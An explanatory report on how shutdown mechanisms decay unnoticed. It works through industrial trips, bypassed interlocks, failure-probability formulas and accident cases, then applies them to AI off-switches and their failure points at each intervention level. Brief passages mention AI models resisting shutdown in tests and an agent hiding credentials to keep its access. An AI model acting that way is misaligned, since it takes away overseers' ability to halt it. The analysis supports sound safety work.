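# How Shutdown Mechanisms Degrade Without Being Directly Disabled

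## What a shutdown mechanism consists of and how it can fail unnoticed

A shutdown mechanism is an arrangement for bringing a machine or an industrial process to a safe halt when something goes wrong. Examples include the red button beside an escalator, the sensors and valves that shut down part of a refinery when the pressure climbs too high, and, in principle, the controls with which a company could halt an artificial intelligence (AI) system that had begun to do damage. People usually call such AI controls a kill switch. Here, the plainer term "off-switch" means any arrangement by which people can halt an AI system, from revoking a single AI agent's access to cutting the power to a data centre. An AI agent is a system that can act as well as answer, using tools such as a browser or a payment account.

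A shutdown mechanism is idle nearly all the time, so one that has stopped working looks much like one that works. It can fail without anyone deciding to remove it. A valve seizes, or a temporary override stays in place for a year, and the plant runs as before.

### One trip, link by link

Take a vessel in a chemical plant into which a pump feeds a reactive liquid. If the pressure rises too far the vessel may burst, so engineers fit a trip, an automatic shutdown that acts when a measured condition crosses a limit. A sensor on the vessel measures the pressure and sends an electrical signal down a cable. A logic unit, which may be a set of relays or a small dedicated computer, compares the signal with the limit. Once the pressure passes the limit, the logic unit cuts the current to a valve on the feed line. Until then compressed air has been holding that valve open against a spring; now the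 air escapes, the spring drives the valve shut, and the feed stops. (A power cut would shut it too, which makes the design fail-safe.)

Engineers call the valve the final element because it carries out the shutdown. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and final elements that are separate from the plant's ordinary controls.

Guidance on control systems from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats everything the safety function needs as part of the safety system, including electricity and compressed air. Any part of that system can fail. For example, dirt can block the narrow pipe between vessel and sensor, or a technician can isolate the sensor for calibration and forget to reconnect it. HSE says the actuators, which include the valves and the machinery that moves them, are often the least reliable part of a trip. This is not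 surprising, since the valve has to move on command after standing still for months, while the sensor and the logic unit are active all day.

Many stops also depend on a person. Where an operator has to act, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system and typically assumes that he or she will fail to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce that to one in a hundred. The stop path, the whole chain a halt depends on, therefore includes noticing the danger, deciding what to do, sending the command and taking the action that stops the system.

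Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice more than a device. His cases show that the people in a shutdown mechanism need authority, among other things. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators", who are not always the people closest to the danger. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a refinery standard that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

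The authority to shut a system down does little good if the people who hold it misread what is happening. In November 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff blamed condensate collecting in the vent pipes, a familiar problem, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. The release killed four workers.

Even when people are allowed to act and can see that they should, they sometimes do not. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another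 rider that July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

### Interlocks, bypasses and hidden faults

An interlock is a device that blocks an action until a safety condition holds. A microwave oven's interlock, for example, stops the microwaves when the door opens. An interlock resets itself, so the oven can start again once the door is shut, whereas a trip normally stays tripped until someone resets it. US rules require every oven to have two independent interlocks and, according to FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, a monitoring system that stops the oven if one or both of them fail. Under the rule's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the oven must then stay inoperable "until repaired".

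The monitor makes a failed interlock obvious by stopping the oven from working. Without it, if the contacts of one interlock welded together, the other would still cut the power when the cook opened the door, and the oven would behave exactly as it did when new. The owner would believe it had two protections when it had only one, and ordinary cooking would never reveal the difference. This is a latent failure, a fault that shows only when someone tests the mechanism or needs it.

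A repairer who wants to watch the oven run with the door open might clip a wire across the interlocks. The wire is a bypass, a deliberate override, meant to be temporary, that keeps an interlock or trip from acting. Safety then depends on the repairer remembering to remove it. An owner who resents the monitor's interruptions might have it rewired so that it only lights a lamp. The monitor would still detect the failed interlock, but the oven would keep running. A trip or alarm that still detects a fault but is set not to act is called an inhibited trip.

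Microwave ovens have had faults of this kind. *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring*, a notice from the US health department (HHS), dealt with wiring errors that left ovens running after the door opened. HHS asked manufacturers to make such errors impossible or harmless. One suggestion was to put the two interlocks on opposite sides of the electrical supply, presumably so that a single crossed wire could not defeat both. The FDA has also received reports of ovens that appear to keep running with the door open.

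### Why nothing shows

An ordinary control valve moves all day, so if it sticks, the flow goes wrong and somebody investigates. A shutdown valve may stand open for years. If it seizes in that position, it looks the same from the control room as a working valve, because open is its normal position. HSE uses the term "low demand" for safety systems that are needed no more than once a year.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* divides random failures by their effect. Safe failures can shut the plant down when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip. Dangerous failures can keep the system from operating when it is needed. They stay undetected unless built-in diagnostics catch them, and the chance that one has occurred grows with time until someone finds and repairs the fault.

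A spurious trip stops production, so a maintenance crew responds within hours, but a dangerous failure has no immediate effect. An old mechanism that gives no trouble may be in good order, or its only remaining faults may be dangerous ones that nobody has noticed. Ten uneventful years are not enough to tell which if the mechanism was never needed or tested in that time.

HSE's inspectors expect periodic testing, but the same guidance lists reasons why tests miss faults. Staff cannot test some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, without destroying them. They cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure cannot be tested for directly. Sometimes the test method is too weak to reveal a fault, such as one in a duplicate channel.

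### The same chain in an AI system

AI off-switches have much the same links. Monitoring software acts as the sensor, a rule or an on-call engineer decides whether to halt the system, and the final element may be a circuit breaker, a blocked connection or a revoked credential (the password or digital key that lets software into an account). Such a halt can work without the model's cooperation. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends it. Revoking that program's credential stops the email from being sent, whatever the model outputs.

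Commercial products already work this way. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials involved. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a control that sits outside the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, so that the agent cannot override it. A plant's safety system is likewise separate from its ordinary controls.

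The sensing end looks weaker, and a working final element does nothing about an incident that no one has noticed. Axios also reports a test of monitoring at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Where a halt could act is the subject of a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, who themselves compare AI kill switches with safety instrumented systems, sort the possibilities by "intervention level". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch there, and an owner need not be the company that developed the AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white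 paper from Brown University, name the responsible parties on a similar ladder of six rungs, with a reason why each rung might fail. The two schemes do not line up exactly, but they combine well enough:

| Level | What a halt does there | Who controls it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Disconnects one chip or a whole site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
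| Electricity grid | Cuts the site's outside supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running |
| Network | Blocks one internet address or many connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | One path stays open |
| Model access | Closes the interface (API) through which other software reaches the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
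| Harness and agent credentials | Blocks the harness or revokes the agent's keys | Developer, cloud provider, or the company using the agent | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |

A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. Unplugging a data centre disrupts many more people than unplugging one chip, so Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials look for the least disruptive measure that stops the incident. To do that, someone has to work out where the incident comes from, who owns the relevant switch, how to reach that owner and how to verify that the halt took effect. The stop path therefore includes up-to-date telephone numbers as well as circuit breakers. It is also split between parties. In Perez's analysis, the developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system.

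Pulling the plug can shut down an AI system, but someone has to be willing to do it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND, who considers a local cut-off technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." But he thinks the incentives work against using even an easy switch, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. Legislators have concentrated on whether the switch exists. A bill in Congress would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

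Outsiders can learn little about the condition of these controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and included emergency stops among the features it covered. It relied on public information and correspondence with developers, without independent testing. Of its 240 safety-related entries, 135 had no public information. Even a complete entry would show only that a developer describes an emergency stop, not that the stop works.

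### Removal, resistance and decay

An off-switch can fail for largely unrelated reasons. Someone may have removed it, as when a company decides that a stop command is more trouble than it is worth and deletes it. In that case someone made a decision, and there is at least in principle a person to ask about it. The system may also resist being shut down. Some AI models have done this in contrived tests, which, as Perez notes, show that the behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

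The switch may also have decayed, which is the subject of this report. Decay can happen without anyone deciding to give up the protection or trying to defeat it. A bypass is a borderline case because someone chose to install it. But the repairer who clipped a wire across the interlocks meant to disable them only for an afternoon, and they stayed disabled for five years.

When a shutdown mechanism fails, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether the cause was an agent's resistance or human neglect. Colgan and colleagues list credentials that no human knows about as one reason why revoking an agent's access might fail. An agent could have created those credentials to preserve its access, or an engineer could have issued them for a demonstration and never recorded them. The engineer example is an inference from how industrial safeguards lapse, not a documented AI incident. The cause affects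 which remedy will work. Placing the controls beyond the agent's reach, as Perez recommends, helps against resistance but doesn't fix a switch that nobody has tested since it was installed.

Decay takes five main routes:

- Overrides: a bypass or an inhibited trip outlasts the job that justified it.
- Failed parts: a component sticks or expires, or one cause disables several safeguards together.
- Lost knowledge: the manual disappears, or the people who understood the mechanism leave.
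- Outgrown reach: the plant or the AI system changes until the switch no longer covers all of it.
- Disuse: the switch works, and nobody uses it.

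## Calculating how often an untested switch will be dead

Each of these routes can leave a shutdown mechanism that looks sound but would not work. Engineers estimate how common that state is by calculating the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the mechanism does not work when it is needed in an emergency. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also defines it as the average share of time the mechanism is out of action. A value of 0.01 therefore means that the mechanism would fail in one emergency out of a hundred, and that it is dead for three or four days a year on average. Because the number is an average over many mechanisms or many years, it cannot show whether a particular switch works today.

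### One device and a perfect test

Suppose that a shutdown valve develops latent failures at a steady rate of 0.02 a year, or one for every fifty years of service. Engineers write this rate as λ (lambda). Suppose too that a crew tests the valve every T years, finds any fault and repairs it on the spot. Just after a test, the chance that the valve is dead is zero. The chance then rises by about 0.02 a year until the next test brings it back to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Each tooth climbs in a nearly straight line to λT, and its average height is half of that:

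average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

With a yearly test, this comes to 0.01. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2024), which is industry guidance, derives the formula by integrating λt over one test interval, which gives λT²/2, and dividing by T to get the average. The true probability rises slightly more slowly than λt because a valve that is already dead cannot fail again, but the difference is small at these values, where the exact average is 0.0099.

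When a yearly test does find a dead valve, the valve has been dead for six months on average. Most tests find nothing, however. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with a failure rate slightly lower than this one would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one, while a site with 25 such devices could expect a failed test about every two years. A site with a single shutdown valve is therefore unlikely to be able to estimate λ from its own records and has to get the figure from elsewhere.

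The international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts mechanisms that are needed no more than once a year into four safety integrity levels, which are bands of this probability:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100-fold |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000-fold |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000-fold |
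| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000-fold |

The risk reduction is one divided by the probability of failure. The valve in the example fails in one emergency out of a hundred, so one accident happens where there would have been a hundred. This 100-fold reduction puts the valve on the border between levels 1 and 2.

A complete stop path is more likely to fail than its valve alone. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic unit and the final element, an approximation that works when all of them are small. If the path also needs an operator to act, HSE's usual assumption that the operator fails one time in ten brings the total to about 0.11, even if the sensor and logic unit never fail. The same document gives a rule of thumb that emergencies should be much rarer than tests. Otherwise, an emergency is likely to expose a fault before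 a test does.

### Faults the test cannot find

In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen list the requirements for a perfect test. The test conditions must match those of a real emergency, the test must reveal every latent failure without causing new ones, and the repair must leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough.

Test coverage is the share of latent failures that a test can reveal. Faults outside it stay in place until someone overhauls or replaces the device, or until an emergency exposes them. If the coverage is C and the crew replaces the device after M years, the average becomes the sum of two saw-teeth, a short one for the faults that the test finds and a long one for the rest:

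CλT/2 + (1 − C)λM/2

Suppose the yearly test finds 60% of faults and the valve stays in service for 15 years. The first term is 0.6 × 0.02 × 1/2, or 0.006. The second is 0.4 × 0.02 × 15/2, or 0.06. The total of 0.066 is more than six times the figure for a perfect test, and the risk reduction drops from 100-fold to 15-fold. Running the same test every month would only lower the total to 0.0605, because nine-tenths of the original total comes from faults that the test never finds.

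A coverage of 60% is plausible. Valve Magazine (2017) puts the effectiveness of a test that moves a valve through its full stroke at about 70%, and possibly much lower if the valve has to shut tightly, since a valve can close all the way and still leak. With 70% coverage, the result in the example is 0.052. Control Global's *SIS*, a trade article, plots a valve over service lives of 10 and 15 years and finds that it can fall below level 1 once the interval between tests exceeds three or four years.

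HSE's document uses invented figures to illustrate the calculation for a valve that the crew can test fully only when the plant shuts down, once every four years. With a failure rate of 0.016 a year, the average probability that the valve will fail when needed is 0.032. The crew then adds a partial-stroke test every three months, moving the valve a short way and back while the plant runs. This test catches a valve that has stuck open or a solenoid (the small electrically operated valve that releases the air) that will not vent, but it misses a valve that moves without closing completely and a group of unknown faults. The average falls to 0.015, less than half its previous value. Even if the crew repeated the partial test every hour, the average could not fall below 0.014, because the faults it misses would still go undetected until the four-yearly shutdown.

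Rausand and Lundteigen explain that some companies add partial tests to make the valve more dependable. Others add them to postpone the expensive full test, and this delay keeps the probability of failure unchanged.

### Time spent on bypass

The calculation so far covers faults that nobody knows about. A bypass is different, since somebody at least knew about it when it went in, but an emergency during a bypass finds the valve just as useless. Lundteigen and Rausand include known outages, such as repairs, whenever the plant keeps running through them. Extending their reasoning to bypasses is a small step. If operators bypass the valve for 5% of the time, about 18 days a year, it is certain to fail during that 5% and has its ordinary chance of failing during the rest:

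0.05 + 0.95 × 0.066 ≈ 0.11

The risk reduction is now about 9-fold, too low for even the lowest safety integrity level. The valve is no worse than the one that gave a 100-fold reduction, and the crew still tests it every year. The difference could easily be missing from a calculation made when the plant was designed. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, a 2015 comparison of calculation methods, does not include bypasses in its list of what such a figure has to take into account, which consists of the arrangement of the devices, failure rates, common causes, the frequency and effectiveness of tests, and repair times.

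Known outages can add far more to the probability of a failed shutdown than hidden faults do. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, either of two devices can shut the plant down, and hidden faults alone give a probability of about 0.000026 that neither will work when needed. Repairs take a month. If the crew disconnects both devices for that month while the plant keeps running, the repairs add 0.00146, more than fifty times as much. If the crew disconnects only the faulty device, the repairs add about 0.000037. If the crew stops the plant during the repairs, they add nothing, because there is no process to shut down.

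### Why a second device helps less than expected

The obvious remedy for an unreliable valve is a second valve on the same line, so that either one can stop the flow. Go back to the yearly test that finds everything. If the two valves failed independently, the chance that both were dead at time t after a test would be (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. For λ = 0.02 that is 0.00013, or 75 times better than one valve. (Squaring the single-valve average would give 0.0001, which is too low: the crew tests both valves on the same day, so both are at their worst together just before the next test.)

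Valves do not fail independently, though. The same bad batch of grease can seize both, or the same technician can reassemble both wrongly. A single cause of this kind defeated the two trip breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in 1983. Engineers usually allow for it with the beta factor, β, the share of failures that strike all the devices at once. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) gives the formula for two devices that a crew tests together:

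((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers separate failures that overlap. The second treats the pair as a single device with failure rate βλ, because a common cause disables both valves. With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.00011 and the second is 0.001, so common causes make up 90% of the total. The second valve therefore reduces the probability of failure 9-fold, instead of the 75-fold reduction expected if all failures were independent. A third valve would lower the total only from 0.0011 to 0.0010.

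The answer depends heavily on β. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the usual range for well-designed equipment is 1% to 10%, with higher values for devices that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. At 20%, the value that paper uses for poorly separated devices, the second valve helps less than fivefold. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derived values from operating experience for the petroleum industry. Anyone estimating β for an AI system would have to start from the design. If the control that revokes an agent's credentials and the control that closes the model's interface both sit behind one login system, a failure of that login takes out both, and counting them as two independent switches would be a mistake. (This is an inference from the industrial model.)

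Poor testing also makes a pair of valves less reliable. With 60% test coverage, a 15-year life and β = 0.1, Rausand and Lundteigen's version of the formula gives about 0.011 for two valves, which is slightly worse than one valve with a perfect test.

Staggering the tests takes little extra effort. If the crew tests one valve in January and the other in July, and checks the second valve at once whenever the first is faulty, a common-cause failure can stay hidden for only half as long. By the association's formulas, this roughly halves the total for the perfectly tested pair, from 0.0011 to 0.0006. The association says that testing a safety system's inputs in rotation like this would be very unusual.

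### Software breaks when someone changes it

Software does not corrode while idle, as a valve can. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models safety software as a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of failure. Given the same inputs and sound hardware, unchanged code should work as well in its tenth year as in its first week, so its probability of failure does not follow a saw-tooth and λT/2 does not carry over directly.

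The risk of failure rises when the code, or something around it, changes. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) describes a failure rate that declines during testing and then jumps in operation whenever someone introduces a change. An AI off-switch depends on software used for other purposes, including account permissions, network rules and the agent's harness. An engineer who renames an account can break the stop path without knowing it exists. This example is an inference, not a documented incident.

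To adapt the model, count releases instead of years. Suppose that each release has a probability p of breaking the stop path, and that a break stays in place until the next test, which finds and repairs it. The chance that the path is still intact after k releases is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or close to e^(−pk). If there are n evenly spaced releases between tests, the average share of time that the stop path is dead is:

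1 − (1 − e^(−pn))/(pn)

This is the exact form of the saw-tooth average, with pn in place of λT. When pn is small, the result is close to pn/2, but at a software company pn can easily be too large for that approximation. The table shows the share of time the stop path is dead for a company with 50 releases a week, spread over five working days. The inputs are illustrative and were not measured on a real AI system.

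| Chance that a release breaks the stop path | Quarterly test | Weekly test | Daily test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 21% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 0.25% | 0.05% |

In the middle row, even with only one harmful release in a thousand and quarterly tests, which would be frequent for the valve, the stop path is dead about 26% of the time on average because 650 releases go out between tests. That is more than twice the figure for the badly tested, bypassed valve. By the end of the quarter, the chance that the stop path is dead is nearly one half. Weekly tests bring the average down to 2.5%. A company that releases more often has to test more often to keep the average from rising.

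These figures assume that a test catches every fault, but software tests have gaps in coverage too. Cloudflare (2025), which handles traffic for many websites, described a case in ordinary software, with no AI involved. Its engineers had successfully used a kill switch several times to turn off misbehaving traffic rules. In December 2025 they first applied it to a different type of rule, one that calls up a further set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but later code tried to read the result of the skipped rule, which did not exist, and crashed. The incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The coding error had gone unnoticed for many years, through every earlier use of the switch.

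The release model would not have predicted this, because the error was old and no recent release had broken the switch. The error is like the valve faults that the test does not cover. Similarly, a drill that halts one kind of AI agent may provide little evidence about whether the same command would cleanly halt another kind.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas for valves assume that λ stays constant over a device's useful life. The 61508 Association calls this a useful approximation but warns that site conditions can easily shift reliability by a factor of three in either direction. The 0.066 calculated for the valve with 60% coverage could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2. Releases vary even more, and p is an average that counts a correction to a help page and a new permissions system as one release each.

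Repairs may not be perfect. A crew can leave a valve worse than it was, or forget to remove the bypass it fitted for the test. In software, the repair is a new release, which may break something else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses how to treat a fix when demonstrating that safety software works. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume the fix made no difference, than to start counting again from zero.

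The beta factor accounts for devices that fail together, but the average probability of a dead switch also assumes that emergencies arrive independently of the switch's state. For AI, this may be the least safe assumption in the calculation. A company that deploys a new model with new tools and permissions may introduce an unfamiliar danger and break the stop path in the same week. The chance that the switch is dead when needed would then be higher than the yearly average. This is also an inference, but plants face a similar problem during start-ups and maintenance, when operators are more likely to have bypasses in place.

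Valve engineers can look up failure rates in industry databases, but published values of p may not exist for the stop paths of AI systems. A company could measure its own p by testing the stop path after every release and counting the breaks. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a break, which would take 60 weeks at 50 releases a week. The tests would be useful from the start, because any break they can detect would last only until the test after that release.

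## Bypassed interlocks and inhibited trips

An override that has caused no trouble is easy to use again, so a safeguard can be bypassed more and more of the time. The habit often starts with an operating problem, such as a machine that will not start when staff follow the written procedure. Someone finds that overriding an interlock solves the problem, nothing bad happens, and the override becomes routine. Staff may be right that it is harmless under the conditions they know, but an accident becomes possible when those conditions change while the interlock is still bypassed.

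### The heater at Institute, West Virginia

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) traced the causes in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The vessel, called a residue treater, cleaned waste solvent that contained methomyl, a toxic chemical used to make an insecticide. Hot solvent in the vessel broke the methomyl down, and the plant then burned the solvent as boiler fuel. The breakdown gives off heat and speeds up as the temperature rises. At about 135 °C, methomyl broke down as fast as it came in. In a colder vessel, the methomyl would accumulate, and if the mixture then warmed up, all of it could react at once.

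At startup, operators therefore had to fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent, then circulate and heat it, before opening the valve that let in the waste. Interlocks kept that valve shut if the vessel was too cold, its pressure was too high or the solvent was not circulating.

The original design set the minimum temperature at 85 °C, but early runs at that temperature left too much methomyl in the solvent. Later studies put the minimum at 135 °C, and engineers added a heater to reach it. More than one operator told the CSB that the heater could raise the solvent only to about 130 °C. At that temperature the interlock, working correctly, still held the valve shut, so the operators could not start the vessel by the written procedure.

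When the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target, some operators bypassed the temperature interlock and opened the valve by hand. The first methomyl to arrive gave off enough heat to warm the vessel the last few degrees. This did no harm because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent. Bypassing the interlock required a password that the operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during startups so that operators could override safety systems that were getting in the way.

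Bayer could have discovered the practice in 2005, when a team reviewed the hazards of the unit. The team covered 37 sections of the process in 12 meeting days, and most of the operators assigned to it attended for only a few hours. It assumed that staff followed the procedures and that the interlocks were always active. It apparently never heard about the weak heater, and it concluded that the temperature interlock would "function as intended". The team noted that operators could get into the control system and make unauthorised changes, but it recommended nothing to stop them.

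### The restart

In the summer of 2008, Bayer replaced the corroded residue treater with a new vessel and gave the methomyl unit a new computer control system. Stocks of methomyl were running low, and the operating team decided to restart before the work was complete, although managers had set no deadline. Some of the new screens showed quantities in unfamiliar units. One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" about the amounts to feed in. Many staff had been working 60 to 70 hours a week.

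A missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent mixture upstream, so the methomyl stayed dissolved when it should have formed crystals. Operators opened a centrifuge, found no crystals and concluded that the unit had not yet made any methomyl. The methomyl was actually passing into the waste stream, where its concentration reached as much as 40%, nearly twice the usual level. The staff did not review laboratory results that showed far too much methomyl in the waste stream.

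At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, the operator in the control room opened the waste valve by hand. The vessel was nearly empty, and nobody had filled it with clean solvent or heated it. The temperature interlock was on bypass, which some operators were used to. The circulation interlock was also on bypass, because the programmers of the new control system had left it that way. Either interlock would have kept the valve shut if it had been active. At the 6 a.m. shift change, the night crew did not tell the day crew that the vessel was filling.

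When an operator started the circulation pump that evening, the vessel's contents were only at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then climbed steadily, as it would in a normal heating cycle, but the steam valve on the heater was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl and a related chemical as they broke down. At about 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The control-room operator suspected a blocked vent pipe, a common problem on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. as they approached it. One man died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

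The vessel's relief system could handle a mixture with less than 2% methomyl, but the CSB estimated that the mixture contained at least 40%. County officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. Flying debris hit the shield around a tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

The operators had good evidence that they could safely bypass the interlock when the vessel held hot solvent at 130 °C. They had no such evidence for a cold, nearly empty vessel, but the bypass removed the protection in both cases. A stronger heater would have made the bypass unnecessary, and a lower temperature limit might have done the same. If chemists had found that 125 °C was a safe starting temperature, an interlock set there would have allowed the usual startups and still blocked the one on 28 August. (This is an inference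 from the temperatures the CSB reported, not a CSB proposal.) Both solutions depended on someone reporting the heater as a defect, and the bypass made that less urgent.

The CSB's statements conflict on what managers knew. Its report describes managers as too remote from daily operations to know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But in a news release from the CSB (2011), its investigations manager, John Vorderbrueggen, said this had happened in earlier operations "with managers' knowledge". The two statements may refer to different levels of management. Supervisors who stayed logged in so that operators could override safety systems presumably knew about the overrides, but the people above them may not have.

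In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same unit killed one worker. Investigators recommended that the plant revise its procedures for bypassing interlocks to cover temporary bypasses, such as those during startup. The 2008 explosion happened during a startup with interlocks bypassed.

### The furnace at Rotterdam and the reactor at Pasadena

On 21 August 2017, a furnace caught fire at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam. In this type of furnace, gas burners heat a liquid that flows through metal tubes, and the flow keeps the tubes from overheating. An interlock therefore cuts off the gas when the flow is too low.

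The refinery had already recognised the danger of leaving this interlock on bypass. *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), reports that the company had programmed a timer that ended the bypass after five minutes of low flow. But the company left the older manual bypass switches, which had no timer, in place beside the equipment. Operators felt that five minutes was too short, so they routinely used the manual switches and skipped the company's procedure for managing bypasses.

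Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019), a paper by two ergonomics consultants, describes the events of that evening. A short circuit in a compressor cable led to the shutdown of all six furnaces in the unit. The shift team decided to restart them quickly to avoid shutting down the whole unit. During the restart, the pump that fed one furnace stopped. The control-room operator did not know that the spare pump was under maintenance. About 250 alarms were arriving every ten minutes.

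The low-flow interlock then blocked the furnace from restarting. The operators assumed the flow meters were faulty. At 8:29 p.m. the team bypassed the interlock at the local control panel, and a minute later the burners were on. A tube with no liquid flowing through it overheated and split, and the crew detected a fire at 9:22 p.m.

The Openbaar Ministerie's *Feitenrelaas bij persbericht* (2023), a statement of facts from the Dutch public prosecution service, reports that over 109 tonnes of liquid escaped and most of it burned. The prosecutors said that Esso should have fixed the cause of the pump failure before lighting the furnace, and that its staff had used bypasses that were not allowed. Nobody was hurt, but the unit stayed shut for about a year. The refinery's technical staff later studied the timer and concluded that five minutes had been enough. The Rotterdam operators therefore seem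 to have worked around a time limit that they only believed was too short, unlike the operators at Institute, whose heater was inadequate.

A fire at Kuraray America's plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, injured 23 workers in May 2018. High pressure in a reactor opened its emergency relief system, which released flammable ethylene through a horizontal pipe into an area where contractors were working. Welding probably ignited it. The CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists "Safety Interlock Disabling" as one of 17 safety issues, along with the direction of the pipe, the presence of workers not needed for the startup, and alarm management. Because the plant had so many other problems, this case is weaker evidence about bypasses than the other two.

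Kuraray's workers were also starting up their plant, after a maintenance shutdown. Interlocks are often bypassed during startups, because one that requires a minimum temperature or flow can't be satisfied while the plant is still cold or has nothing flowing through it. Startups are also dangerous, so operators tend to be tempted to bypass an interlock at the time they need it. The earlier estimate of about 0.11 for a valve on bypass 5% of the time assumed that emergencies were no more likely during a bypass. If half of all emergencies came during that 5%, the probability that the valve would fail in an emergency would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.066, or about 0.53.

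### False alarms

The interlocks at Institute and Rotterdam correctly blocked the restart. People also disable safeguards because of unnecessary shutdowns and false alarms.

A spurious trip also makes the next real one easier to dismiss. The Rotterdam team dismissed a real trip by blaming the flow meters, and Human Factors Engineering raises the question of whether the same alarm had been wrong in the weeks before the fire. If it had, the team's mistake would be easier to understand.

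Something similar happened at Institute during the fatal startup. A trip kept stopping the centrifuges because the liquid level in them was too high, so the operators bypassed it and ran the machines by hand. The level really was too high because the methomyl was not crystallising, and that same fault later overloaded the residue treater. But the new control system also had a faulty relay that stopped the centrifuges when it shouldn't have, and the operators thought the two problems were connected.

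An air monitor near the unit was supposed to detect leaks of methyl isocyanate, but it began giving false alarms in May 2008 and was still out of service in August. On the night of the explosion, Bayer's emergency staff did not know it was out of service, and they took the lack of an alarm as a sign that no methyl isocyanate was escaping.

The best-known allegation of an inhibited alarm concerns the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's former chief electronics technician, testified that July that the general alarm had been on "inhibited" when he checked it about a year earlier. The control panel would still show a fire or gas leak, but the alarm would not sound across the rig. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), he said that managers did not want false alarms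 to wake people at 3 a.m. He had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports his opinion that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion. (The blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal the well, failed for separate reasons.)

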